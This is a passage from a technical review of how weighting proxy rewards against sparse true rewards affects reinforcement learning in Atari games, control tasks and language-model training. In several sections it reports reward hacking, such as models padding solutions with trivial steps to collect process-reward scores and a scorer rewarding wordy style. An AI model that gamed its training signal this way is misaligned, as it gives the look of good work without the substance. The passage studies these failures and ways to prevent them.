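A related experiment suggests that it is hard to predict which proxies will help. The same researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model, held out from training, as a stand-in for the true reward. The usual test of a reward model is how often it ranks the best of several answers first. The researchers adjusted this test to ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory. The adjusted test usually predicted the gain in true reward better than the original, but its correlation with the gain stayed below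 0.4 for every language model.

### Distant targets and the temptation to quit

*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a sparse reward slows learning. The learner chooses one number per episode and tries to hit a target value. With the dense reward, the penalty grows with distance from the target, so moving closer always raises the reward. With the sparse reward, the learner gets a bonus near the target and almost nothing elsewhere.

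With the dense reward, the time to reach the target grows with the logarithm of the starting distance, so doubling the distance adds a fixed amount of time. In the simplest version of the sparse case, the time grows roughly with the exponential of the squared distance, measured in effective widths. The effective width combines the size of the target with how widely the learner explores. Reaching the target from six widths away takes roughly 100,000 times as long as from three.

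A dense proxy could remove most of this delay without being accurate. If it is centred slightly off the target, it quickly brings the learner to within about one width of the target, where the sparse reward is strong enough to guide learning. Under the blended reward, the learner then settles somewhere between the proxy's centre and the target.

A dense proxy that steers the learner away from the target hinders training. Vastola and colleagues add a cost for effort, which draws the learner toward zero. If we treat this cost as the proxy, the total reward is a fixed weighted sum. Near zero, the sparse true reward has almost no effect on learning, so the learner may stay there and never find the target, which they call quitting. This can happen even if reaching the target would give a much higher weighted sum. Keeping the proxy weight low enough to preserve the best policy therefore does not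 guarantee that training will find it.

Exploring more widely can remove the trap. In the simplest version, the quitting and target solutions can't both exist if the effective width is more than about 0.38 times the distance from zero to the target. In simulations, learners did well when they explored widely at first and less later, as long as they didn't switch too early. The model has only one action per episode, and it leaves out methods that learn to predict future reward, which would probably reduce the delay.

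In problems with many states, a rough hint about where reward lies can reduce the exploration a learner needs. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues give the example of a learner that starts in the middle of a maze and, with a good hint, can skip searching half of it. Their algorithm's hint is an approximate value for each state, which scales a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and caps the learner's estimates of future reward. They prove that the learner can rule out many states after a few visits, as long as the hint, multiplied by some known or learned factor, is never below the true value. The bonus shrinks with every visit, so the hint speeds up learning without changing which policy the learner finally prefers. In a fixed weighted sum, the proxy's influence doesn't shrink, so it can change that preference.

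### Is learning from outcomes inherently harder?

Under certain conditions, a learner can learn efficiently without step-by-step rewards, although these examples might suggest otherwise. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares learning from a dataset that gives the reward for every step with learning from one that gives only the total reward for each attempt. It proves that, under these conditions, learning from the totals requires more data by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps H.

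Their method looks for a reward function for individual steps whose sums best match the observed totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards, and any standard algorithm can learn from the result. With N attempts, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most of order

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions)/N),

where C is the largest factor by which the policy visits any state-action pair more often than the policy that collected the data.

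Surprisingly, C concerns single steps rather than whole attempts. Errors in the step rewards could in principle cancel out in the data, with one step's reward too high and another's too low, and then add up under a new policy. The proof rules this out for states that the data visit often. What happens after such a state depends only on the state, not on how the learner got there. If the errors before or after it varied a lot, they would therefore sometimes fail to cancel and would show up in the totals.

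Jia and colleagues conclude that if step rewards work better in practice, the likely cause is the algorithms, not a lack of information in the outcomes. This is a serious objection to the idea that sparse outcomes always need a proxy, but a proxy could still help. Since the error grows with H^(3/2), where H is the number of steps, the guarantee may require H³ times as much data, or 1,000 times as much for ten steps. The guarantee also requires the set of candidate reward functions to include the true one.

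The coverage condition is especially hard to meet for language models. When each token is an action, the state contains all the text so far, so the last state is practically the whole attempt. Covering individual steps then amounts to covering complete attempts, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in discussing a related training method. In the earlier example of a 200-token response, C is already about 190 million.

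The result also assumes that someone has collected suitable data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that must explore for itself. They give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes if some single distribution of data would cover everything the candidate policies might do. But they also construct two-step problems, with a reward that depends on d features, where a learner that sees only the outcome needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d. If the learner sees a reward after each step, about d²/ε² attempts are enough to get within ε of the best return.

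Chen and colleagues also show that fitting a reward function first and then exploring based on it can fail completely. If the fitted function is wrong about some region, the learner may keep collecting data that never correct the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by adjusting the reward function and the estimates of future reward together.

Both papers compare outcome rewards with *accurate* step rewards. Neither shows that a biased proxy would do as well as accurate step rewards, or that a common algorithm such as GRPO makes good use of outcome rewards. GRPO still gets no gradient from a group whose rewards are all equal, even if a better algorithm could learn more from the same data.

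Step rewards computed from outcomes can also be unbiased. Jia and colleagues prove this for the advantage function of any fixed policy, which is the expected true return after taking an action minus the expected true return before choosing it. With these advantages as the proxy, each policy's proxy return equals its true return minus a constant, so the blend has the same best policy at every weight. Without the subtraction, the proxy can make a worse policy optimal, because it rewards the learner again at every step for return that was already expected before the action.

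Developers can estimate advantages by completing a partial solution many times and counting the successes, but this is difficult exactly when the true reward is sparse. If 2% of completions from some step succeed, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Reducing that error to half a point takes nearly 800 completions for a single step. A trained scorer needs much less compute, but its errors reintroduce the bias.

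## What happened when the weight was varied in games and control tasks?

In games and simulated control tasks, researchers can measure the true reward at any proxy weight, so they can see how much of it a blend loses. Training on a blend can produce a low true return for two reasons. The best policy for R + wP may itself have a low true return, in which case better training won't help. Or that policy may have a high true return, but the learner gets stuck before finding it. If a known policy beats the trained one on both true return and blended return, the learner was stuck. Most published experiments report only the true score, so readers often have to work out which reason applies by doing arithmetic on the rewards.

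### The corridor task

In many of these experiments the proxy is a novelty bonus, which rewards the learner for reaching unfamiliar situations. A common version is random network distillation (RND), in which one neural network learns to predict the output of another whose parameters are random and fixed. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar screens.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small navigation task to show how such a bonus can mislead a learner. The learner earns a true reward of 1 for every step it spends at a goal at the top of the map. A corridor along the bottom contains dots that move to new random positions each episode, so they produce novelty bonuses throughout training. The learner sees only a 5 × 5 patch of the map. Over five runs of each kind, learners trained on the blend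 collected less true reward than learners trained on the true reward alone.

Ignoring travel time, staying in the corridor is optimal for the blend only if w times the average bonus there is more than 1 per step. If it is less, the goal would give more blended reward, and the learner stays in the corridor only because it found the dots first. Chen and colleagues describe the corridor as a possible local maximum where the learner may never discover the goal. This suggests that the learner is stuck, although they also warn that a blend can have a different optimum from the true reward.

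### Sixty-one Atari games

Chen and colleagues then trained on 61 Atari games, using a single weight that worked well across games. They compared methods by pairing runs on the same game and checking which scored higher, counting a tie as half a win. The blend beat the true reward alone with a probability of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so adding the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. Their own method, which adjusts the weight during training, beat the true reward alone with a probability of 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67).

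This measure ignores the size of each win, and some of the differences were huge.

| Game | True reward alone | Fixed weight | Fixed weight, true reward rescaled | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,146 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 48,303 |

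In Montezuma's Revenge, a learner without the bonus almost never finds any reward, so the gain there has to come from better learning.

Dividing the true reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation eliminated the loss in James Bond. This changes the balance between the two rewards, so the original loss probably came more from their relative scale than from the bonus itself. In Elevator Action, the same rescaling recovered very little of the lost reward. The scores don't show whether the remaining loss occurs because the weighted sum has a different optimal policy or because the agent got stuck while learning.

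Chen and colleagues list 30 games where the fixed blend did better than the true reward alone. Measured relative to random play, the blend's score on those games averaged 385 times the score from the true reward alone, but the median was 1.2 times. Nearly all of that average comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the score without the bonus was close to zero.

### No single weight worked everywhere

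Chen and colleagues tried five weights in each of six games, from weights that made the bonus much smaller than the true reward to weights that made it much larger. The two rewards were about the same size at w = 5 in Venture, w = 23 in James Bond and w = 388 in Enduro, so the same weight gives the bonus a very different influence in each game.

None of the five settings helped in every game. Making the two rewards about equal greatly improved results in James Bond but worsened them in Yars' Revenge. James Bond is supposed to be easy to explore, yet a bonus larger than the true reward did better there than a very small one. With a fixed proxy and perfect training, true return can't rise as w increases. Unless this result was noise, the learners with the small bonus had not reached the best policy.

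The adjusted weight outperformed the fixed ones even when the researchers tuned the fixed weight for each game. Their method searches for the policy with the highest blended return among those with the best possible true return. Friedlander and Tseng used this same selection problem to find the safe threshold, and in a finite problem any fixed weight below the threshold solves it. Since nobody knows the best true return in advance, the researchers also train a second policy for the true reward and use it as a benchmark.

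The training reward is (1+α)R + P, which corresponds to w = 1/(1+α). When the blended policy earns less true reward than the benchmark, α rises and w falls, and the opposite happens when it earns more. In the corridor task, w rose for roughly the first half-million steps, levelled off once the learner found the goal, and fell after about a million steps.

Lowering the weight on a fixed schedule also worked better than keeping it constant, but the adaptive method beat the schedule with a probability of 0.59. In most games, w fell over time. In Carnival, it rose late in training and the score jumped. The method can't set w to exactly zero, because that would require an infinite α. Chen and colleagues blame this for a poor result in Enduro with a different curiosity bonus.

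### Why novelty bonuses are an imperfect test

The results on fixed blends assume that the proxy reward for a given state and action stays the same. A novelty bonus usually shrinks as states become familiar, so the blend changes even if w doesn't. Chen and colleagues cite this as one reason multi-objective methods, which need fixed reward functions, don't solve their problem. If the bonus fades to zero everywhere, only the true reward is left in the blend, and any remaining shortfall in true reward must come from training that got stuck or ended too soon.

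Some bonuses, like the one for the moving dots, never fade. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, study such bonuses by working out their optimal policies directly, which sets aside the difficulty of learning. In their example, a machine has an alarm that might ring one day. At the start, the learner can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring or turn on a display that shows a digit in a random colour. The learner chooses the digit by pressing a button. A bonus for surprising observations favours the display for any discount factor between 0 and 1. The learner already knows the display's probabilities, so watching it teaches nothing, but each new colour is still hard to predict.

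A bonus based on counts shrinks with repetition, but its total keeps growing. If the nth sighting of something adds a bonus of 1/√n, the average bonus falls toward zero, while the total after n sightings is about 2√n. How much the bonus shifts the optimum therefore depends on the horizon and the discounting.

Zheng, Ma and Wang (2022), in *CIM*, used a bonus for spreading visits evenly over the states. They point out that because this bonus doesn't converge to zero, adding it to the true reward leaves a lasting bias in the final policy. So they reduced the bonus's weight as the learner began to earn true reward, which did better than a constant weight in tests on simulated robots and simpler control tasks. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar warning about persistent bonuses and also allows the weight to decay.

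### Auxiliary rewards that don't fade

Gupta and colleagues, in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, ran a cleaner test, using auxiliary rewards that stay the same throughout training. In their grid world, reaching the goal gives 100 points and entering the centre cell gives 50 every time. Learners trained on the plain sum could end up cycling around the centre. Two visits to the centre give as much reward as the goal, so unless episodes are very short or discounting is heavy, adding the auxiliary reward shifts the optimum from reaching the goal to cycling, much like the loop beside a distant goal.

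In the CartPole experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the learner probably got stuck on a poor policy. The learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the true reward is 1 per step, up to 500. When they added an auxiliary reward for copying the actions of a bad policy, learners trained on the plain sum got a true reward of only 9. But a learner that copies the bad policy collects the auxiliary reward for only nine steps before the pole falls. A policy that balances the pole for 500 steps and happens to match the bad policy on a fifth of its pushes would collect the auxiliary reward 100 times. Balancing should therefore have the higher blended return, unless the auxiliary reward also penalises other actions or discounting is heavy.

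The paper's own method scored 475 with the same misleading reward. It trains a policy on a combination of the two rewards, measures the policy's true return, and changes the combination to improve that return. The weights can differ between states. In the grid world, the method learned to penalise entering the centre.

The plain sum did well when the auxiliary reward was good. With a reward for copying an effective CartPole policy, it scored 499, slightly above the adaptive method's 487. In MountainCar, where a car must build momentum to climb a hill, both methods scored 0.99 with a reward for following a known good strategy. With a reward for high speed, which is only partly helpful, the plain sum scored 0.63 and the adaptive method scored 0.90.

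Gupta and colleagues also varied a weight directly in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The true reward is for moving forward, and the proxy subtracts a penalty for the force the robot applies to its joints. At the usual weight, all the methods appeared to learn. When the researchers made the penalty four times as large, only the adaptive methods made progress. Standing still incurs almost no penalty, so it maximizes the plain sum if the weight is high enough. The learning curves don't show whether four times the usual weight is high enough for that, or whether the learners gave up on moving too early.

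### When only the weights are wrong

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed training rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. Four of these rewards had the same components as the true reward but gave one component too little weight. We can write them as R + wP, where R is the true reward and P is the proxy. For example, if the true reward subtracts a penalty for changing lanes, training with half that penalty is the same as training on the true reward plus a proxy equal to the penalty, with w = 0.5.

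Three of these four training rewards did no apparent harm as the networks grew. One gave too little weight to acceleration in traffic, another to health costs in the pandemic, and the third to smooth movement in Riverraid. The fourth penalised lane changes too lightly, and it caused a sudden drop in the true reward. Of all nine training rewards, five lowered the true reward, four of them suddenly.

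These drops occurred as the neural network got larger, with the reward weights held constant. Larger networks tended to earn more of the training reward and less of the true reward. The three-policy example shows how this can happen. At w = 0.65, C has the highest blended return, but B comes close. Training a small network that can represent only A and B would produce B, which has a true return of 9. Training a larger network that can also represent C would produce C, which has a true return of 0.

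So a shifted optimum may do no damage until the learner is capable enough to find it. Longer training can also expose the damage. In Riverraid, when training gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward at first rose along with the training reward, then fell. A developer who chooses a weight using a small model or a short run could therefore find it harmful in a larger model or a longer run.

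### Newer sweeps

In sweeps published in 2026, the best weight still depended on the task. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger bonuses improved results in River Swim, which is hard to explore, but harmed them in Puddle World and Mountain Car, which need less exploration. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) tests a bonus for reaching states where the learner's actions strongly affect what happens next. On a maze task, weights of 3, 10 and 30 all beat training without the bonus. On a task with a cube, 10 worked best and 3 helped only slightly.

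*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared fixed weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 on a bonus equal to the error in predicting the next state. It used five grid tasks, most of which involve finding keys or opening doors. The results for each weight varied a lot between tasks and between runs. Too high a weight could destabilise training, and too low a weight often led to too little exploration.

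Their alternative learns a separate weight for each state. It raises the weight where a larger bonus tends to come before a high true return and lowers it elsewhere. The method's results were strong or the best on four tasks, and the learned weights fell as the policies improved. It had no clear advantage in a large empty room, where nearly every true return was zero until the learner reached the goal, so there was nothing to correlate the bonus with. The method therefore helps least when the true reward is sparsest. A high correlation also doesn't prove that the bonus was useful, since states near the goal come before high returns anyway.

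Nguyen and Nguyen rescale the prediction errors in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then replace negative values with 0. The bonus therefore doesn't fade in the usual way, and would hardly change if every error shrank to a thousandth of its size. After this rescaling, it can average at most 0.5 per step.

Their method also multiplies its learned weights by 0.001. If the same factor applied to the fixed weights, the largest was effectively 0.002, and at γ = 0.99 the bonuses from wandering forever would total at most about 0.1. Reaching a goal worth 1 would then still be optimal unless it was more than about 230 steps away. Most of the differences between the fixed weights would therefore come from how well the learners trained, though some episodes in the hardest task last more than 200 steps.

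### Stuck at a safe weight

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of learners getting stuck. In one task, the learner has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

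The researchers added one of three other rewards: a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, a "distractor" reward of 0.1/128 for re-entering familiar cells, or a reward of 0.1 for progress along the path. They trained six kinds of network, with and without a novelty bonus called E3B that resets every episode. The table gives the success rates for two of the networks.

| Reward | GRU | GRU with bonus | RetNet | RetNet with bonus |
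|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Goal and penalty | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Goal and distractor | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Goal and progress | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Training failed with both the penalty and the distractor, even though both proxy weights were low enough to keep the goal optimal. With the penalty and no bonus, all six networks had a success rate of 0.00. A learner that stepped off the path 20 times before finding its way would lose only 0.16, so looking for the path was still well worth it, but the trained policies moved randomly among known safe cells until time ran out. With the distractor, success fell to 0.07 or less, although even collecting it forever would be worth only about 0.16 at the discount factor of 0.995.

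A novelty bonus got the better networks moving again, even when it was smaller than the penalty. E3B averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step and a second bonus only 0.3 times the penalty, but both restored success about equally well. E3B may have been large enough to change which policy was optimal. If a learner could earn E3B's average bonus for a full episode, the discounted total would be about 1.9, more than the value of reaching the goal. This might help explain why E3B reduced success for most of the networks with memory when there was already a reward for progress.

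Malegaonkar and colleagues also varied the bonus weight by a factor of ten with the goal reward as the only other reward. Success fell from 0.175 to 0.133 for GRU but rose from 0.300 to 0.475 for RetNet, which was better at remembering the path. The best weight therefore depended on the network, even though the task and both rewards were the same.

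## What happened when the weight was varied in training language models?

Weight sweeps are harder to interpret for language models than for games. Training runs are expensive, so researchers usually try only four or five weights. The proxy is often a second model, and nobody knows in advance where its scores are wrong. In four sweeps from 2026, a moderate proxy weight did best, but the best weight ranged from w = 0.2 to w = 2.33.

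### Repeated steps and how to stop them

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added a process reward model's step scores to a reward for correct answers. The language models learned to repeat simple or unnecessary steps because each one earned another good score.

Suppose a correct four-step solution scores 0.9 on every step. At w = 0.1, its total reward is 1 + 0.36 = 1.36. A wrong solution with the same step scores gets only 0.36, but adding twelve trivial steps that score 0.95 each raises its total to 1.50, so padding can add more reward than a correct answer even at this small weight.

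Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a trivial step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and a doubtful step that scores 0.6 gets −0.3. Padding with trivial steps no longer raises the total reward, but because steps can now only lower it, the model has some incentive to skip difficult ones.

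The second repair rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets 0. If the scores are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the rewards are −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 and 0, which add up to 0.7, the first step's score. The total can't exceed the highest possible score for a single step, however many steps the model adds. If scores run from 0 to 1, a perfectly trained model therefore loses at most w of true return.

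Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step for how much it raises the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. They estimate this chance by having another policy, the prover, finish the solution. If the prover succeeds 20% of the time from the bare problem and 50% of the time after a useful first step, that step earns 0.3. If the next step only restates the problem, the chance stays at 50% and the step earns nothing. A reward equal to the chance itself would give the restatement another 0.5.

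Because these rewards are the prover's advantages, they don't change the best policy at any weight, provided they are exact and include the final verdict. In this example, they would then add up to 0.8 for any correct solution and −0.2 for any wrong one.

The choice of prover still affects learning. If the prover nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, almost every step gets a reward of zero. Setlur and colleagues found that a prover weaker than the model in training could still help it. In their experiments, a trained scorer that estimated these advantages made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as outcome rewards did, and raised accuracy by more than 6%.

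### Training on the proxy alone

Putting a very large weight on the proxy is nearly the same as training on the proxy alone. In a 2025 study of language-model agents, this lowered the success rate from 82% to 70%.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found a much larger effect in a small model. Their proxy was the product of a solution's step scores. After training on it alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 31% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71% after training on correct answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, it solved 14% instead of 40%. A 7B model lost less than one percentage point on either test. The larger model may have been more robust to flaws in the proxy, but the researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters in it, and they list no such restriction for the 1.5B model.

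Multiplying the scores should discourage padding, since adding a step can never raise the product. But the wrong solutions that scored highly tended to have more words and more steps than other wrong solutions. The scorer apparently gave higher scores to a wordy, highly structured style.

On a set of hard problems, the model trained on the proxy averaged 0.51 on the scorer used in training but only 0.03 on an independent scorer. A model trained with VeriGate, the paper's own method, averaged 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. Both models answered less than 2% of the problems correctly, so counting correct answers would hardly have distinguished them.

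Training on the proxy worked better than training on the true reward when the true reward gave almost no signal. Agrawal and colleagues collected 2,969 training problems on which every sampled solution was wrong after one pass through the training data. Training only on these problems gave a MATH500 score of 36% with the proxy and 20% with the true reward.

### *SCRIBE*: a sharp peak at a small share

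*SCRIBE* trains a 4B model on mathematics and tool use. A language-model judge scores each subgoal from 0 to 3, using a checklist for the skill involved. The researchers varied the share of the reward that came from these scores. AIME25 is a mathematics competition, and BFCL tests the use of software tools.

| Process share | w | MATH500 | AIME25 | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 89.1 | 43.3 | 33.0 |
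| 0.1 | 0.11 | 92.1 | 51.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 95.8 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 91.0 | 51.7 | 36.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 82.7 | 33.4 | 29.9 |

At a share of 0.7, training left the model worse than before on all three tests. A share of 0.3 did best on all three, and by a large margin on BFCL, where the shares on either side gained little or nothing. This suggests that the method is very sensitive to the weight, or that the researchers had tuned other settings at 0.3, their default. No run used a share of zero, so the sweep doesn't show how much the step scores helped compared with outcome rewards alone.

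### *SEVA*: a large share for a proxy that is easy to satisfy

In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) found the best result at a much higher share. Their 3B model checks whether a source document supports a claim. It has to quote the relevant passages, reason through them step by step and then give a verdict. The process reward covers the format, the quotations and the reasoning, while the outcome reward covers the verdict and a diagnosis of any error. Their main measure, F1, combines missed errors and false alarms into one score out of 100.

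| Process share | w | F1 | Score for quoted passages | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | below 65 | below 0.92 | about 72% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 66.8 | 0.945 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 68.1 | 0.985 | 98% |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 69.0 | 0.997 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 67.2 | 0.998 | 100% |

The process reward mostly checks form. A quoted passage gets full marks if it has an acceptable length and a valid label, even if it is irrelevant to the claim. The model therefore reached nearly perfect process scores by about step 150 of 350, while F1 kept rising until the end.

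This may be why such a large share did little harm. Once all the responses in a GRPO group have nearly the same process score, most of the differences in reward come from the verdict and the diagnosis. A proxy whose scores keep varying between responses, such as a judge's rating of their reasoning, would continue to influence training at the same nominal weight.

### Two sweeps on search

In *OASES*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each search, the model writes a provisional answer from what it has found so far, and the training program compares it with the known answer. The process reward for the search is how much the provisional answer improves on the previous one.

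In one example, the model has to find a film director's birthday, April 14, 1955. Its provisional answers are April 20, 1962, then April 14, 1950, and finally the correct date. They score 0.333, 0.667 and 1, so each of the two searches earns about 0.33 before weighting. The first search found only the director's name, so the date in the second answer must have come from the model's memory or a guess. A reward for improvement can therefore credit a search for information it didn't return.

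The process rewards for a question add up to the last provisional score minus the first. If the last provisional answer is as good as the final answer, this total equals the true reward minus the first score, so it is close to a second copy of the true reward. On the 2WikiMultihopQA test, the best weight was w = 0.6 for a 7B model and w = 0.2 for a 14B model.

The quality of the provisional answers mattered at least as much as the weight. Zhang and colleagues normally train the model on these answers as well as on search. When they used the process reward without training on the answers, the 7B model did slightly worse on all three tests than a version with neither the reward nor the training. On HotpotQA, for example, it scored 57.2 rather than 58.4.

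Sun, Wu and Mao (2026) use a different proxy for a similar task in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*. They use the probabilities the model gives to its own words to estimate how reliable its current conclusion is. A step without a search scores well if the conclusion is already reliable, and a search scores well if the results make the conclusion more reliable. The process reward is the average of the step scores. The correct answer has a weight of 0.8 and the process reward has a weight of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, so w is 0, 0.125, 0.25 or 0.5. A 3B model's accuracy rose from 61.2% at w = 0 to 63.8% at 0.125 and 65.9% at 0.25, then fell to 64.5% at 0.5.

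Sun and colleagues converted the model's confidence into an estimate of reliability by measuring how often the model was right at each level of confidence. At the best weight, using raw confidence instead lowered accuracy by 4 points to 61.9%, barely better than with no process reward. Accuracy differed less among the three nonzero weights, by at most 2.1 points.

| Work | Model size | Test | Best w | As a share |
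|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SCRIBE* | 4B | AIME25, MATH500, BFCL | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 3B | ClearFacts | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B | 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14B | 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Sun and colleagues | 3B | Seven question sets | 0.25 | 0.20 |

These proxies differ in range and meaning, so their best weights don't provide a general recommendation. For example, Sun and colleagues' process reward runs from −1 to 1, twice the range of a score from 0 to 1.

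### How reliable are the peaks?

AIME25 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 63.3% and 51.7% amounts to three and a half problems. *SCRIBE* averages eight runs, which reduces random variation, but the test still covers the same 30 problems. If the runs are repeated attempts by one trained model, they also don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. The 3.7-point gain on MATH500 is more convincing because it amounts to about 18 problems.

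Yuan and colleagues evaluated their sweep on ClearFacts, a test with 1,590 claims. At an accuracy of 69%, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the 0.9-point difference between shares of 0.5 and 0.7 is too small to show which is better.

The failure of the run without a process reward in that sweep is also hard to explain. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to groups in which nearly every response gets the same reward. But about 37% of responses earned a reward at the start, and if each response had that chance independently, all eight rewards would match in only about 2.5% of groups. In any group with both successes and failures, GRPO gives at least one response an advantage of 0.9 or more in size, yet the reported advantages never exceed 0.15. Perhaps the model got most claims either always right or always wrong, or the reported figures are averages, or something else went wrong in that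 run. Until someone explains this, the gain over w = 0 is weaker evidence than it looks.

Sun and colleagues tested on 51,713 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the peak at w = 0.25 isn't due to which questions they asked. It could still be due to chance in training, because they report one figure per weight and no variation between random seeds.

Zhang and colleagues report two scores for the 7B model on 2WikiMultihopQA: 58.14 in their main results and 59.69 in their comparison of variants. The difference of 1.55 points gives a rough idea of how much such results can vary, and it is larger than the 1.05 points that the process reward added on the same test.

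Choosing the weight on the test set makes the best result look better than it is. If five weights were equally good and each score had a random error of 1 point, the best of the five would on average score 1.2 points above their true level. *SCRIBE* and the paper by Yuan and colleagues both ran their sweeps on their main tests, and the best score in Sun and colleagues' sweep is also their main result for the 3B model. Zhang and colleagues took their validation data from the benchmark they were testing on, but their default weight of 0.5 was not the best for either model size, so they apparently didn't choose it for its score in the sweep.

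A weight that improves scores on one test may also lower them on another. Yuan and colleagues' trained model gained 4.1 F1 points on ClearFacts and 10.6 on TruthfulQA but lost 2.6 on HaluEval. They attribute the drop to the reward given for diagnosing errors, which gives the model more ways to earn reward when it rejects a claim.

### Using step scores only when every sample fails

VeriGate replaces the fixed weight with a rule. Training uses only the true reward if some of the sampled solutions to a problem are right and others are wrong, only the step scores if all of them are wrong, and neither if all of them are right. For the 1.5B model, all eight samples failed on 46% of the MATH training problems at the start and on 40% after one pass of ordinary GRPO, so training would often use the step scores.

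The table gives the 1.5B model's accuracy in percent. AMC is another competition.

| Training method | AMC | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 15.1 | 71.1 | 39.8 |
| Product of step scores only | 3.6 | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| Product of step scores, only when all samples fail | 25.3 | 71.0 | 39.6 |
| VeriGate's step scores on every problem | 7.2 | 67.7 | 34.0 |
| VeriGate | 27.7 | 72.1 | 41.6 |

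The rule prevented most of the damage from both kinds of step score. GRPO cancels w when every sample fails, so a tiny weight has its full effect there but almost none when the samples include both successes and failures. Applying the rule to the product of the step scores is therefore almost the same as using a fixed blend with w close to zero, except that the fixed blend would still train on the proxy when all the samples are right.

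The improvement over the true reward alone is modest. Agrawal and colleagues report relative gains, averaged over six tests, of about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model, but average accuracy rises by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Most of the 7B model's 12% gain comes from solving one more AIME problem out of 30, which counts as a 50% gain on that test.

VeriGate could still encourage padding when all samples fail. It credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then subtracts the group's average. Suppose one wrong solution has four steps, another has eight, and every step scores 0.8. Five of the longer solution's eight steps get positive credit, compared with only one of the shorter solution's four. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all of these sums equally has no effect, but this doesn't rule out an advantage for longer solutions.

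They also mixed the two rewards on every problem, adding the true reward to each step score with a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Raising this weight brought no consistent improvement and sometimes reduced accuracy, particularly on GSM8K and AMC. In the form R + wP, where w is the weight on the proxy, these settings run from the proxy alone down to w = 1. Four of the five best values of w in the other sweeps are below 1, so this experiment doesn't show that a smaller fixed weight on the proxy would have failed.

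### When the final answer is the proxy

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) count a solution as correct only if the answer and every step are right. By that standard, a correct final answer is a proxy for a correct solution.

Models with 100 million parameters were trained on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem comes from a known graph of calculations, so a program can check every step exactly. The training problems had 11 to 14 operations, and the test problems had 15 to 20.

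Adding step accuracy to the reward raised the success rate on the longer problems by 4–5%. The best mixture weighted the final answer at 0.2 and step accuracy at 0.8. A stricter reward, which gave credit for the final answer only if every step was also correct, did even better.

The models did best when trained on the true reward alone, because the researchers judged them by that same strict standard. The true reward is sparse, but the models could sometimes earn it because the practice problems were hard but not out of reach.

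The step check here was exact, but a learned step scorer can give higher scores to a style of writing than to sound reasoning. These results therefore don't show that a learned scorer should be given a share of 0.8.

### Why a best weight above zero doesn't contradict the theory

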